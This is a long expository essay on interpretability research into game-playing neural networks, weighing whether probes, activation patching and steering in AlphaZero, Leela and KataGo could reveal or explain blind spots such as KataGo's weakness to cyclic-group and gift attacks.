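AlphaZero learned chess entirely from self-play, so it could not have copied any human concepts in its activations from human games. McGrath and colleagues looked for such concepts using positions from 100,000 human games. They took most of their concepts from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and added 116 of their own, such as forks and pins. For each numerical concept, they trained probes on 100,000 positions and tested them on 30,000, at every layer and at many checkpoints.

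Probes found many concepts in AlphaZero's network. After 64,000 training steps, a probe could predict Stockfish's overall score from the tenth layer with r² above 0.75. Other probes accurately predicted whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network's activations reflect the opponent's possible replies as well as the current position.

The probes that failed are more relevant to finding blind spots. Probes for some concepts scored close to zero at every layer, and a disproportionate number of these concepts concerned pawns. McGrath and colleagues attribute this to there usually being more pawns on the board than other pieces, so the penalty on the probe's weights makes pawn concepts harder to read. If so, the low scores don't show that AlphaZero is weak at judging pawns. Probes for threats and for differences in material scored well in early layers and much worse in later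 ones, which suggests that the network uses this information for further calculations and then drops it or stores it differently.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar drop in a network that plays at grandmaster level. Probes detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones, although the deeper layers are responsible for its better play. A probe's failure to find a concept is poor evidence of a weakness, because these networks play extremely well even when probes can't find many human concepts in them.

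One check by McGrath and colleagues comes close to a method for finding weaknesses, though they were not looking for any and report none. They examined the largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's score. In 12 of these positions the probe rated White higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can leave out such captures because Stockfish's search handles them, so the fault lay in the labels and not in AlphaZero. Still, looking at what the worst errors had in common revealed the concept "the queen can be captured" without anyone having to think of it in advance.

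Lovering and colleagues wanted to find weaknesses as well as strengths. They studied an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. They chose nine concepts that Hex players teach to beginners, most of which are patterns that guarantee a connection whatever the opponent does. For each concept, the researchers built 2,500 artificial 9-by-9 boards by placing the pattern and scattering enemy pieces around it. They also built 100 boards per concept to test the agent's behaviour. For the connecting patterns, the agent wins a test game if it responds correctly to an attack on the pattern, and otherwise loses.

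By the end of its training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win. It did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them, and wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests. The concepts for wasted moves were also harder to read with probes than the other concepts. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent has no reason to avoid a wasted move when the result is already settled, which makes this a very mild weakness.

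The probes and the behavioural tests agree, but the researchers ran no intervention, so nobody knows whether the poor representation causes the wasted moves. The behavioural tests would have revealed the problem without the probes. During training, the agent also began to improve on the behavioural tests before the probe results improved. Lovering and colleagues think that the search discovers a concept first and the network learns it later. At those checkpoints, a weak probe result would have wrongly suggested a problem in the full program.

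### Showing that the network uses what a probe reads

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, normally combines its network with search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched the search off and asked whether the network itself works out future moves. The network's layers keep a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it fairly easy to study where the network stores information about a move.

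The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning line. They removed the puzzles that Leela failed and those that a smaller, weaker network could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough for the latter. That left 22,500. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. A probe on Leela's network predicted where the player's second move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

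Jenner and colleagues then tested whether these activations affect Leela's choice of move. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board, chosen to change Leela's preferred move while hardly affecting the weaker network. They ran Leela on the original puzzle but replaced one square's activations with those from the altered board. When they did this at layer 10 for the square where the player's second move would land, the log-odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. By comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares with no obvious role averaged 0.55.

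They also identified a component that passes information from the landing square of the second move to that of the first. Setting a single number in it to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. This is strong evidence, well beyond what a probe can provide, that the network uses information about future moves when it chooses the current one.

Jenner and colleagues' work could not have revealed a blind spot, however, because they had discarded every puzzle that Leela got wrong. They did so because there is little point in looking for the right continuation inside a network that may never have found it. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended this work and found that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead and along several lines of play. Cruz also found that the network's look-ahead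 varies greatly between positions, so good average results do not show that look-ahead works in an unusual kind of position.

### A weakness found from inside

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles that Leela fails. They fed the activations from each intermediate layer into the policy head to see which move the network would choose if its computation stopped there. In many failed puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not at the final one. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues.

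The look-ahead seems to work normally in these positions. Probes could still read the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% in solved puzzles, and the interventions had similar though somewhat smaller effects. So the network had largely computed the winning line, but its top move was a different one. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network's top move was a quiet one. In 97% of the puzzles, the value head rated the position after the correct move above the position after the policy head's top move.

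Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play too strongly. To test this, they added a fixed vector to the activations near the end of the network, a technique called steering. They calculated the vector from ordinary positions, and it made the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 92.4%, up from 88.6%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. Adding random vectors instead helped far less.

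This is the best evidence in this section that looking inside a game-playing network can uncover a systematic weakness. The researchers identified a kind of position in which the network errs, a probable cause, and a change that removes most of the errors. However, they don't describe exactly how the network implements its preference for safety, and the steering results don't quite fit their explanation. With the same steering vector, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles for which no layer had ever produced the right answer. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making the network more aggressive in general, which helps with puzzles.

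The puzzles also came with answers, so anyone could see that Leela was failing them without examining the network's internals. Examining the internals made it possible to sort the failures by cause. The reported recovery rates imply that roughly 450 of the 1,140 or so failures in the general set were forgotten puzzles, and that in the rest the network never found the solution.

Search corrects most of these errors too. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training, the correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. Cyclic groups are a much more serious problem. Even when KataGo searches with ten million visits a move, it still loses most of its games to the cyclic adversary.

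### Concepts that people don't have

Probes of this kind can find only the concepts that someone thought to label. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to do without labels. They represent a concept as a direction v in the network's activations, and they find it by comparing lines of play. At a given position, AlphaZero's search prefers one continuation over others. Schut and colleagues looked for a v with few non-zero entries such that, at each step t,

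v · z(preferred line, t) ≥ v · z(inferior line, t)

The vector then stands for some quality that is more present in the lines that AlphaZero prefers. (If the preferred line avoids something, the inequality is the other way round.)

Most of the vectors found this way are useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They first tested whether an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero could learn each concept from example positions. For this they used the latest checkpoint that chose the same move as the final network in fewer than 20% of the examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct better than activations from human games, which removed 27.1% of those left.

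Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept and acknowledge that the players may have improved partly by learning to expect strange moves in general.

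Schut and colleagues distinguish knowledge that only machines have, knowledge that only humans have, and knowledge that both have. Their study searched for the first kind and did not look for weaknesses. Recognising a doomed cyclic group is knowledge of the second kind, because a decent human player can do it and KataGo can't.

The method also takes the program's judgement as the standard, since a puzzle solution counts as correct when it matches AlphaZero's move. In a position where KataGo needs to rescue a ring of its stones, its search would prefer a line that ignores the danger. If the method were applied there, v would capture whatever makes that line look attractive to KataGo. The filter for teachable concepts might not help, because an earlier checkpoint can learn a consistent mistake as easily as a good idea.

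Supporters could answer that people need to understand a program's ideas before they can see where those ideas fail, and that a grandmaster who studied such a vector might notice a mistake. That is possible, but the grandmasters would have to be looking for errors, and in this study they were trying to learn from the program. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) go further in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, proposing that language models teach people such concepts in conversation. They concede that this approach may miss important behaviours, and that inspecting a model directly may be better for safety-critical uses.

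### Could probes have predicted the cyclic failure?

None of these studies tried to predict KataGo's weakness to cyclic attacks, so the question is hypothetical. It is whether a researcher in 2021 could have predicted the weakness with KataGo's weights and plenty of computing power, without ever having heard of cyclic attacks.

To probe for the concept "this group closes on itself", a researcher would first need to think of it. Existing lists of Go concepts would probably not have suggested it. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) describes using linear probes to look inside Go programs for concepts taken from people's comments on 10,000 games, such as ladders, cuts and shape. Commentators talk about what happens in games, and large rings rarely form. But a researcher could still have thought of the concept, since Wu had noticed without any probes that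 other programs misread cyclic groups.

Supporters of concept discovery can reasonably reply that fitting a probe is automatic, so a researcher could test hundreds of concepts, including simple geometric ones that no commentator would mention. An obvious one to try is whether a group has a hole in it. The researcher might not even need to think of that concept. McGrath and colleagues examined their probes' largest errors, and the researcher could do the same with a probe for something as broad as "this group is alive" and notice that many of the worst errors involve rings.

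This reply mostly answers the objection that nobody would have thought of rings. But a long list of concepts would produce a long list of apparent gaps, and judging by chess, most of them would be harmless. For the broad concept, KataGo already forecasts who will own each point at the end of the game, so a researcher can compare that forecast directly with the correct answer, and a probe adds little. In either case, errors involving rings will show up only if some of the test positions contain rings.

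Large rings are rare in normal games, so it is hard to collect enough examples to train a probe. McGrath and colleagues used at least 50,363 training positions for each yes-or-no concept, half of them positive examples. If one position in a million contained a large ring (a made-up rate), collecting 25,000 examples would require searching 25 billion positions.

The researcher could build the positions instead, as Lovering and colleagues did for Hex. A short program can draw a ring, make a second version with a gap in it, scatter other stones around both, and label each position correctly. Schut and colleagues' method might also need fewer positions, since they report that it uses labelled positions efficiently.

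But once the researcher has boards with rings on them, the simplest test is to give them to KataGo and check its win estimates. That would expose the blind spot without examining any activations. The best argument for still using a probe is that its labels are easier to produce. A computer can tell whether a ring is closed, but someone has to read the fight to know whether the ring is doomed, and KataGo can't do this reliably because it misjudges these same fights. A researcher with several hundred shapes to check might therefore use probes to decide which ones are worth building and solving realistic fights for.

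Probes would reveal KataGo's blind spots only if they gave different results for the shapes it misjudges, and there is little reason to expect this. If a probe for closed rings failed, the cause could be a blind spot, but it could also be one of the harmless explanations that apply to pawns in chess. A successful probe could be more misleading, because the researcher might then rule out rings as a blind spot. If Wu is right that the network counts the same eyes or liberties repeatedly, it could represent the ring accurately and still misjudge it.

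Probing for life and death might not help either. If 10 positions in a test set of 100,000 contained doomed rings, a probe that got all 10 wrong and everything else right would still be 99.99% accurate.

Jenner and colleagues and Sandmann and colleagues separated what a network represents from what it uses, and the same methods should work on Go. A researcher could find the activations that lead KataGo to recognise that a group is doomed, close the group into a ring, and check whether those activations still have their effect. If they didn't, the researcher would have good grounds for predicting that KataGo can lose large rings in real games. But the experiment involves running KataGo on the same group with the ring open and closed, so the researcher would see the problem from the change in KataGo's win estimate before looking at the activations.

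## Explaining a known blind spot from inside the network

KataGo often rates a doomed group as safe when it forms a large closed ring, but judges almost the same position correctly if the ring has a gap. David Wu proposed an account of the faulty calculation. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations with the ring open and closed to find where in the network the error appears. Wu and Wang's team already knew which positions to examine, which made their task easier than predicting a blind spot.

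### Counting round a ring

Wu's hypothesis is based on how information moves through KataGo. Most of the network consists of convolutional layers, in which each point on the board receives information only from itself and the eight points around it. Wu compares this to the game of telephone.

Under these conditions, counting a group's liberties is simple. Each stone adds its own liberties to the count arriving from one side and passes the sum to the other side. In Wu's example, a stone receives a count of three from the east, has one liberty of its own to the north, and so passes a count of four to the west. A second count travels in the opposite direction. At each stone, the two incoming counts plus the stone's own liberties give the group's total.

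This works for any group without a loop, because both counts start at the ends of the group and cover every stone once. A ring has no ends, so the counts keep going around it and add the same liberties again each time.

Suppose that 16 black stones form the outline of a five-by-five square. White stones fill every point next to the ring on the inside, and other white stones surround it on the outside, leaving Black four liberties, one at the middle of each side. Now replace one corner stone with a white stone. The ring has a gap, but the white stones inside still can't get out, because stones don't connect diagonally. Black also still has four liberties. If the counts move by one stone per layer, the black stone in the corner opposite the gap arrives at these totals:

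| Layers | Total with the gap | Total with the ring closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 24 | 4 | 12 |
| 32 | 4 | 16 |

After eight layers, the two counts have covered half the ring each and the total is right. After that, it is right only for the ring with the gap. In general, a closed ring of n stones with L evenly spaced liberties produces a total of about

2tL / n

after t layers, which exceeds the true number once t is greater than n/2. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of layers, enough for more than two laps of this ring. If Black is in a capturing race against a white group with seven liberties, Black is losing by four to seven. A count of 12 would put Black comfortably ahead, and KataGo would see no need to defend.

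A programmer would avoid the error by keeping a list of the points already counted. Wu argues that a network would need extra memory to do the same and would gain very little from it, since large rings that aren't already safe for another reason probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Small rings cause no trouble, because a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape and the network has to recognise such rings anyway, since they form eyes. Posting as lightvector, Wu adds that many large rings are alive anyway, so the faulty method often gives the right answer for them too.

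Wu was more than 70% confident that this account was right in outline, but also called it a hypothesis "without explicit evidence or confirmation".

KataGo's input already includes liberty counts, but the network still has to work out for itself how many moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. Wu has pointed out elsewhere that this is the number expert players care about. For example, if a group has two liberties, one of which is an eye, and the opponent can't safely fill the other without first making a connecting move, the capture takes three moves. Global pooling doesn't obviously help, because it summarises the whole board and doesn't produce a separate count for each group.

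A harder objection to answer is that the network may have no single counting method. Wu has also described such networks as piling rules of thumb on top of one another, and mentioned positions in which Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group has only one liberty left. Double counting could then be one of several errors.

The role of convolution is doubtful too. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found the same weakness in a program built on a transformer, a design that doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. The adversary's network is also convolutional and far smaller than KataGo's, yet its win estimates in these games seem steadier. In one game that Wang and colleagues picked at random, KataGo's win estimate swung wildly between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, while the adversary's changed slowly. This is only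 weak evidence that a convolutional network can evaluate rings well, because the adversary trained on games in which KataGo kept losing its rings and could have learned to predict those losses without counting anything.

### Why eyes would make a better test

Wu advises anyone who investigates the hypothesis to start with eyes instead of liberties. A group with two eyes lives no matter what surrounds it, and almost every game in the training data confirms this. So if the network counts one eye twice, its prediction should jump from "might die" to "certainly alive".

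In the ring of 16 stones, a single eye would produce this error very quickly. Signals from the eye travel around the ring in both directions and meet on the far side, so the count there reaches two before either signal has completed a lap. If the ring has a gap, the signal arrives from only one direction and the count stays at one.

An inflated liberty count has less predictable effects than an inflated eye count. If the ring has no eyes and all the white groups around it have two, the ring will die however many liberties it has. A network that greatly overcounts the liberties might still judge such a position correctly, and two networks with the same fault might disagree about it. The relevant number of liberties also depends on which enemy group is in the race, and sometimes on a ko. Eyes only need to be counted up to two, so there are fewer patterns to tell apart in the activations. Wu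 reports that the networks' outputs suggest they misjudge eyes on a ring in exactly the same way as liberties.

### Evidence from edited positions

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from Wu's edits to many positions from the adversary's games. Breaking the ring corrected KataGo's evaluation, even when the stones inside remained trapped, as in the example with the white corner stone. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the enemy group inside.

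These edits help to rule out the explanation that KataGo might mistake the whole ring for an eye and overlook the strong enemy group inside it. One player asked about this in the Online Go Server forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*. The reply was that a group can surround a strong enemy group without forming a closed loop, and that KataGo judges those positions correctly. The closed loop must therefore matter in some other way.

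The same reply recommends thinking of the fault as a misjudgement of the ring, whoever owns it. If KataGo overrates rings in general, it should fail both to defend its own endangered rings and to attack its opponent's. Earlier in the *How To Beat KataGo* thread, a player had described something like the second error. When the adversary had the ring, KataGo started a complicated ko fight or played elsewhere instead of simply killing it. The player called this the opposite mistake, but overrating rings would explain both.

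Another post in that part of the thread argued that a network that hasn't learned a concept should make errors in both directions, as self-taught programs do with ladders. Double counting alone can't produce both kinds of error, because it can only make a ring look too strong. The rule of thumb about false eyes, which Wu discussed in the podcast conversation that Go Magic adapted, can make a ring look too weak, because under that rule the two real eyes of a two-headed dragon count as false. The network may well make both mistakes. If so, researchers looking for one faulty calculation would find at most part of the explanation.

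The edits show that closing the ring causes the error, but not that the network counts anything twice, because any calculation that goes wrong on closed loops would respond to the edits in the same way.

### Two channels at layer 26

Wang and colleagues ran KataGo without search and recorded the activations in each main convolutional layer, from the input to the end of the network's main body. They used three minimal pairs of positions, each with the ring closed in one position and open in the other, and a control pair with the ring open in both.

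| Source of the pair | Difference between the positions | State of the ring | Channels M4 and K15 at layer 26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built by hand | Adjacent stones of opposite colours swap places | Doomed | Stand out |
| Game between a researcher and KataGo | One stone changes colour | Doomed | Stand out |
| Adapted from a game against the adversary | One stone moves by one point | Alive | Stand out more faintly |
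| Control, from the same game as the third pair | The latest move is on a different point | Already broken in both | Nothing unusual |

In the first three pairs, closing the ring doesn't change the best move or which groups are alive, and it changes the score by at most one point. Yet many KataGo checkpoints evaluate the two positions in each of the first two pairs very differently.

The researchers also compared nine checkpoints of KataGo on the closed ring from the second pair. One was the network they had attacked, four were older and four were newer. The two newest had trained on positions with rings and evaluated some of these positions more accurately. All nine had similar activations up to about layer 11. After that, the newest checkpoint diverged from the attacked network, gradually at first and then strongly from around layers 21 and 22. When the researchers averaged the activations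 within each channel, the two newest checkpoints both diverged after layer 21.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the misjudgement happens in the later layers, perhaps especially around layer 21. But they compared checkpoints, not open and closed rings, so their comparison shows where retraining changed the network. Retraining might have corrected the faulty calculation itself, or left it alone and added a correction in a later layer. In the second case, the original error could lie well before layer 21.

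At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board between the attacked network and the newest checkpoint, most clearly those labeled M4 and K15. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the closed ring with the open one in the attacked network alone. Opening the ring and retraining the network therefore each changed the activations in a similar way, which suggests that these channels are related to the blind spot.

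It is less clear what the channels represent. A channel that detected rings, or counted liberties along them, would probably change mainly at the stones of the ring, but M4 and K15 change everywhere, and the sign of their activations depends on whose turn it is. A channel that recorded who is winning could easily behave like this. It would have to change between the open and closed positions in the first two pairs, because KataGo's evaluation changes greatly between them. It would also change after retraining that corrected the evaluation, and it would stay the same in the control pair, where the moved stone affects neither the game nor the ring.

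The third pair is the best evidence that the channels respond to the ring itself, because they differ even though KataGo is winning in both positions. However, a small change in KataGo's predicted win probability or score could also explain a faint difference. A useful further control would be a pair of positions without any ring, in which an ordinary group is alive in one and dead in the other, and KataGo's evaluation changes just as much. If M4 and K15 stood out there too, they would probably reflect that evaluation rather than anything specific to rings.

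Wang and colleagues caution that the channels may not be the root cause, because layer 26 comes after the first layers in which the checkpoints differ substantially. They present the channels as a good place to investigate further and perhaps to intervene. Their study didn't include an intervention such as activation patching, and it covers only three rings, which is very few for a weakness that takes so many forms.

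Haoxing Du, who had studied the policy head of Leela Zero, wrote in the LessWrong discussion that a rough explanation of the cyclic attack was probably not that hard to get. But Du had not examined the attack, and added that a group of researchers who looked into a related question about liberty counting "didn't get very far".

In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave and colleagues had already used activations to explain an adversary's success. They trained adversaries against simulated humanoid robots and found that these produced very different activations in the victims' networks than normal opponents did. That result suggests the victims failed because the behaviour was unfamiliar, but it doesn't identify which part of the behaviour was responsible. The minimal pairs in the Go study are more specific because the two positions in each pair differ in almost nothing but the ring.

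### Does KataGo represent rings at all?

Tseng and colleagues write that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". This seems to contradict the activation study, in which some channels clearly respond when a ring closes.

Tseng and colleagues base their view on how programs lose after further training against cyclic attacks. They trained a series of adversaries, each against a program that had learned to beat the previous one. All of the adversaries won by capturing rings, but in different ways. One built a small living group inside the ring, and another built a very large group. Later ones put one or more kos inside, and the last used a small diamond of stones. People would find all these attacks about equally easy to stop, and anyone who knew how to beat one would almost certainly know how to beat the rest. Because the retrained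 programs kept losing to new versions of the attack, Tseng and colleagues concluded that what the programs had learned about rings didn't generalise smoothly from one version to another.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "represent". If a network gives two positions different win estimates, some of its activations have to differ between them, so some part of KataGo was bound to respond to the closed ring. The more informative findings are that the response was concentrated in a few channels, and that the same channels appeared for a hand-built position and one from a real game. Even these findings don't mean that the network has a concept of a ring that it could use to judge new positions.

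Several explanations fit both findings. The network might have no ring detector, and M4 and K15 might only carry the effects of a miscount made earlier in the network. This would fit Wu's hypothesis well, because a network that counts round a loop without detecting that it is a loop will produce different numbers for open and closed rings. The network might instead detect rings but use that information wrongly, or it might detect only some kinds of ring, in which case the three pairs could all have come from kinds that it detects. The studies also examined different networks. Wang and colleagues found the two channels in a network that had not yet been retrained, while Tseng and colleagues drew their conclusion mainly from networks that had trained against cyclic attacks.

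*Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* describes how KataGo's win estimates changed while it was learning from added examples of rings. Someone tracked the estimates on test positions with rings that should live. They should all have been above 90%, but they were scattered, and many dipped partway through the training. The poster interpreted this as a sign that the network had learned too broadly that rings die. To rate rings lower in general, a network has to respond to something they have in common, which could be the loop itself or a side effect of it, such as an implausibly high liberty count.

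On present evidence, "fail to represent" is reasonable if it means that the network lacks a general concept of a ring that it applies correctly whatever the ring's size and contents. Win rates are good evidence for this claim, and the two channels don't count against it. The phrase is too strong if it means that nothing in the network distinguishes a closed ring from an open one.

### The gift attack

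KataGo has another blind spot, with a simpler explanation that came from the network's outputs alone. Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against the strongest KataGo network of December 2023, which had been learning from examples of cyclic attacks for a year. They started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet use rings. The new adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits a move, well above the 64 visits at which they estimate this network becomes superhuman. Training it took about 6% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers call this the gift attack because the adversary wins by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

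In its simplest form, the trick needs three points in a row next to one of the adversary's dead groups. KataGo has a stone on the middle point, and the points on either side are empty. When KataGo adds a stone on one side, the two stones have only one liberty left, on the other side. The adversary plays there and captures both.

KataGo now needs to play on the middle point again to capture the stone that has just taken the pair. The ordinary ko rule allows this, because the adversary captured two stones, not one. But the recapture would recreate the whole board position from before the gift, and positional superko, the version of the superko rule used in these games, forbids that. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary then completes a second eye, which brings the dead group back to life.

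FAR AI's page *Positional adversarial training* follows one game in which this happens twice. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. At move 206 it offers two stones for the first time, which is still harmless, and it keeps making such offers in two parts of the board. At move 263 the adversary completes an eye at the top, which makes any further offer there disastrous. KataGo makes another one there at move 344. The adversary captures the two stones, the superko rule prevents KataGo from recapturing, and by move 347 the adversary's group has two eyes. KataGo still seems to be ahead, but at move 366 it makes the same mistake on the left side and falls decisively behind.

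Wu examined the network's outputs in positions of this kind. KataGo receives the rules of the game as part of its input, so Wu could change only the superko rule and keep every stone in place. The network's predictions stayed the same, although the rule determines whether the dead group can live. The two inputs are like a minimal pair, but they differ in a rule instead of a stone. In Wang and colleagues' pairs, by contrast, closing the ring changed KataGo's evaluation but not the true result.

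Wu's best guess is that the network has generalised too far from ordinary games. The choice of superko rule almost never affects the correct move. Similar shapes come up fairly often in real games, but usually after a different order of moves, so the recapture is legal and the gift does no harm. The network gets very few examples in which the same shape is dangerous. One of its inputs marks moves forbidden by superko, but the recapture becomes forbidden only after the adversary has taken the two stones. To avoid the mistake, the network would have to predict the ban before giving the stones away.

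This account fits the history of the weakness. According to Tseng and colleagues, Wu tested older KataGo networks after the researchers reported the attack and found that they also misjudged these positions. So the training on cyclic attacks probably didn't cause the problem. The account also fits the effect of search. The trick takes only two or three moves, which a deeper search can usually read out, and the adversary's win rate falls at high visit counts.

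The test of the outputs shows that KataGo's evaluation doesn't take the superko rule into account in these positions, but it doesn't show what happens inside the network. An early layer might combine the rule with the shape on the board, and later layers might not use the result, or the network might never combine them. Examining the activations could settle which of these happens.

The explanation also doesn't account for why KataGo gives the stones away. Ignoring superko would make the gift seem harmless, but Tseng and colleagues point out that KataGo would gain nothing from it even if the recapture were legal. Kellin Pelrine, who had already beaten KataGo with the cyclic attack, also learned this attack and used it to beat the December 2023 network at 1 visit a move. According to *Positional adversarial training*, several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. The attackers easily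 built the right shapes, but KataGo didn't offer the stones. The researchers suspect that it offers them only when the values of moves elsewhere on the board are finely balanced, in a way they could not specify exactly.

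## Predicting a failure from a known mechanism

Wu and Wang's team started from games that KataGo had already lost and worked back to a cause. Predicting a failure requires working in the other direction, from a known mechanism to an input that nobody has tested. A 2023 study of Leela Zero, an open copy of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, is a small but clean example. It used a network with 40 blocks of layers and 256 channels. The researchers chose it over KataGo because Leela Zero's input is only the recent positions and whose turn it is, so it has to work out ladders from those, whereas KataGo's input includes a ready-made map of them.

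### A prediction about passing

In Leela Zero, information about a point on the board mostly stays at the corresponding location in each channel throughout the network. Passing doesn't correspond to a point on the board, so the network has to store its estimate of that move elsewhere.

The researchers found where by reading the weights of the policy head, which is simple enough to allow this. Its first layer condenses the 256 channels into two board-shaped grids, and both look like a map of the good moves. One grid sits a row too low, which leaves its top row free, and the score for passing comes mainly from that row. The other grid sits in the normal place and adds a little to the score for passing, with its third row from the bottom counting the most.

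This is a flaw, because a good move on the third row doesn't make passing any better. If the best moves in a position lie on the third row from the bottom, the network should therefore give passing a higher probability than it does when the same board is rotated. The researchers tested this prediction by building such a position and running the network on it in four orientations. The network rated the ordinary moves almost identically in all four, but its probability of passing was two to three times as high in the predicted orientation.

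The prediction came before the test, and the other three orientations served as controls. But the result falls far short of a losing blunder. Suppose the probability of passing rose from 0.1% to 0.3% (invented figures). At 400 visits, with c = 1, the search's bonus for an untried pass would rise from 0.02 to 0.06. The search might try passing somewhat sooner, but the pass would get a low win estimate and the search would return to better moves. KataGo's first adversary won by getting its victim to pass, but in positions where the victim already preferred passing to every other move.

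The researchers concede that their board is fairly artificial. Someone could also have found the asymmetry without reading any weights, by rotating many boards and comparing the outputs, as Fluri and colleagues did in chess. The researchers instead used the weights to work out which board to try.

### Activation patching and ladders

The same study also examined the harder question of how Leela Zero judges ladders. A ladder breaker is a defender's stone in the ladder's path. The researchers generated 50 pairs of boards, with each pair showing the same ladder with and without a breaker. The network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

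To find out which activations carry this difference, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the network on the board without the breaker, but overwrote a chosen channel with its activations from the board with the breaker and let the remaining layers compute as usual. They measured the effect of a patch as

(patched − without breaker) / (with breaker − without breaker)

where each term is the logarithm of the probability of the ladder move. A patch that changes nothing scores 0%, and one that reproduces the whole difference scores 100%.

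Patching a single channel, number 118, in the first five layers scored 79.9%, while the next most important channel scored 15.7%. The average log probability was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, so patching channel 118 lowered it to about −2.88, a probability of roughly 6%. The patch changed only 1,805 numbers, one for each point in each of the five layers. The network also computes the breaker's effect on the ladder almost as early as it can, since information travels at most two points per layer and, in one example, needed at least four layers to get from the breaker to the ladder.

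The rest of the calculation was much harder to trace. To find out how channel 118 gets its values, the researchers used path patching, which overwrites activations only along one route between two parts of the network. They identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that feed into channel 118. Together these reproduced 31.5% of the difference between the boards, about two fifths of what channel 118 reproduces.

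After the first few layers, the information spreads out. A complete map of the network would have 10,240 combinations of layer and channel, while the largest map the researchers knew of, for a small language model, covered 156 components. They decided that mapping the ladder calculation would take too much computing and produce a map too big to mean much.

Channel 118 does not detect ladders either. When the researchers moved one black stone to remove the ladder, the network's choice of move changed completely, but the channel looked almost the same. Some other part of the network must recognise that a ladder has begun, and the study doesn't identify it.

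The researchers also did not use the channel to predict which ladders Leela Zero would misread. They already knew that the network's outputs were much worse for ladders that started out shorter or longer than usual, so they limited their boards to two starting lengths. As in Jenner and colleagues' work on chess, this excluded the positions that the network gets wrong before anyone examined its internals. Patching channel 118 on the excluded ladders could show whether the fault lies there.

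### CoinRun: diagnosing failures and creating them

Researchers have traced more of the computation in agents for single-player games, where the designer of a level takes the place of an opponent. In the video game CoinRun, the agent must dodge buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network to play CoinRun from low-resolution images. They used attribution, which estimates how much each part of a hidden layer raises or lowers an output such as the value estimate. By grouping the results, they found features that respond to particular objects, such as coins or buzzsaws.

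The trained agent failed about one level in 200. The team examined some of these failures step by step and could usually explain them. In one, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw from view while the agent was in mid-air. The agent has no memory, so it behaved as if the buzzsaw had gone. The team also looked for moments when the agent's expectations were badly wrong. At one such moment, the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In all these cases, the team explained the failure only after it had happened.

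The order was different when Hilton and colleagues edited the weights. They reasoned that if a feature really detects buzzsaws, then disabling it should make the agent run into buzzsaws and leave everything else unchanged. They tested each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded the percentage that it failed for each cause:

| Network | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Other or several causes |
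| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Both edits had the intended effect. (Enemies can change direction, which may explain the rise in the third column.) This is good evidence that the features do what the team thought, but the team had itself created the weakness. The team's account of the network was also incomplete, because the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. When the team made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network hit one in 32.2% of levels, far more than the edited network did with visible buzzsaws.

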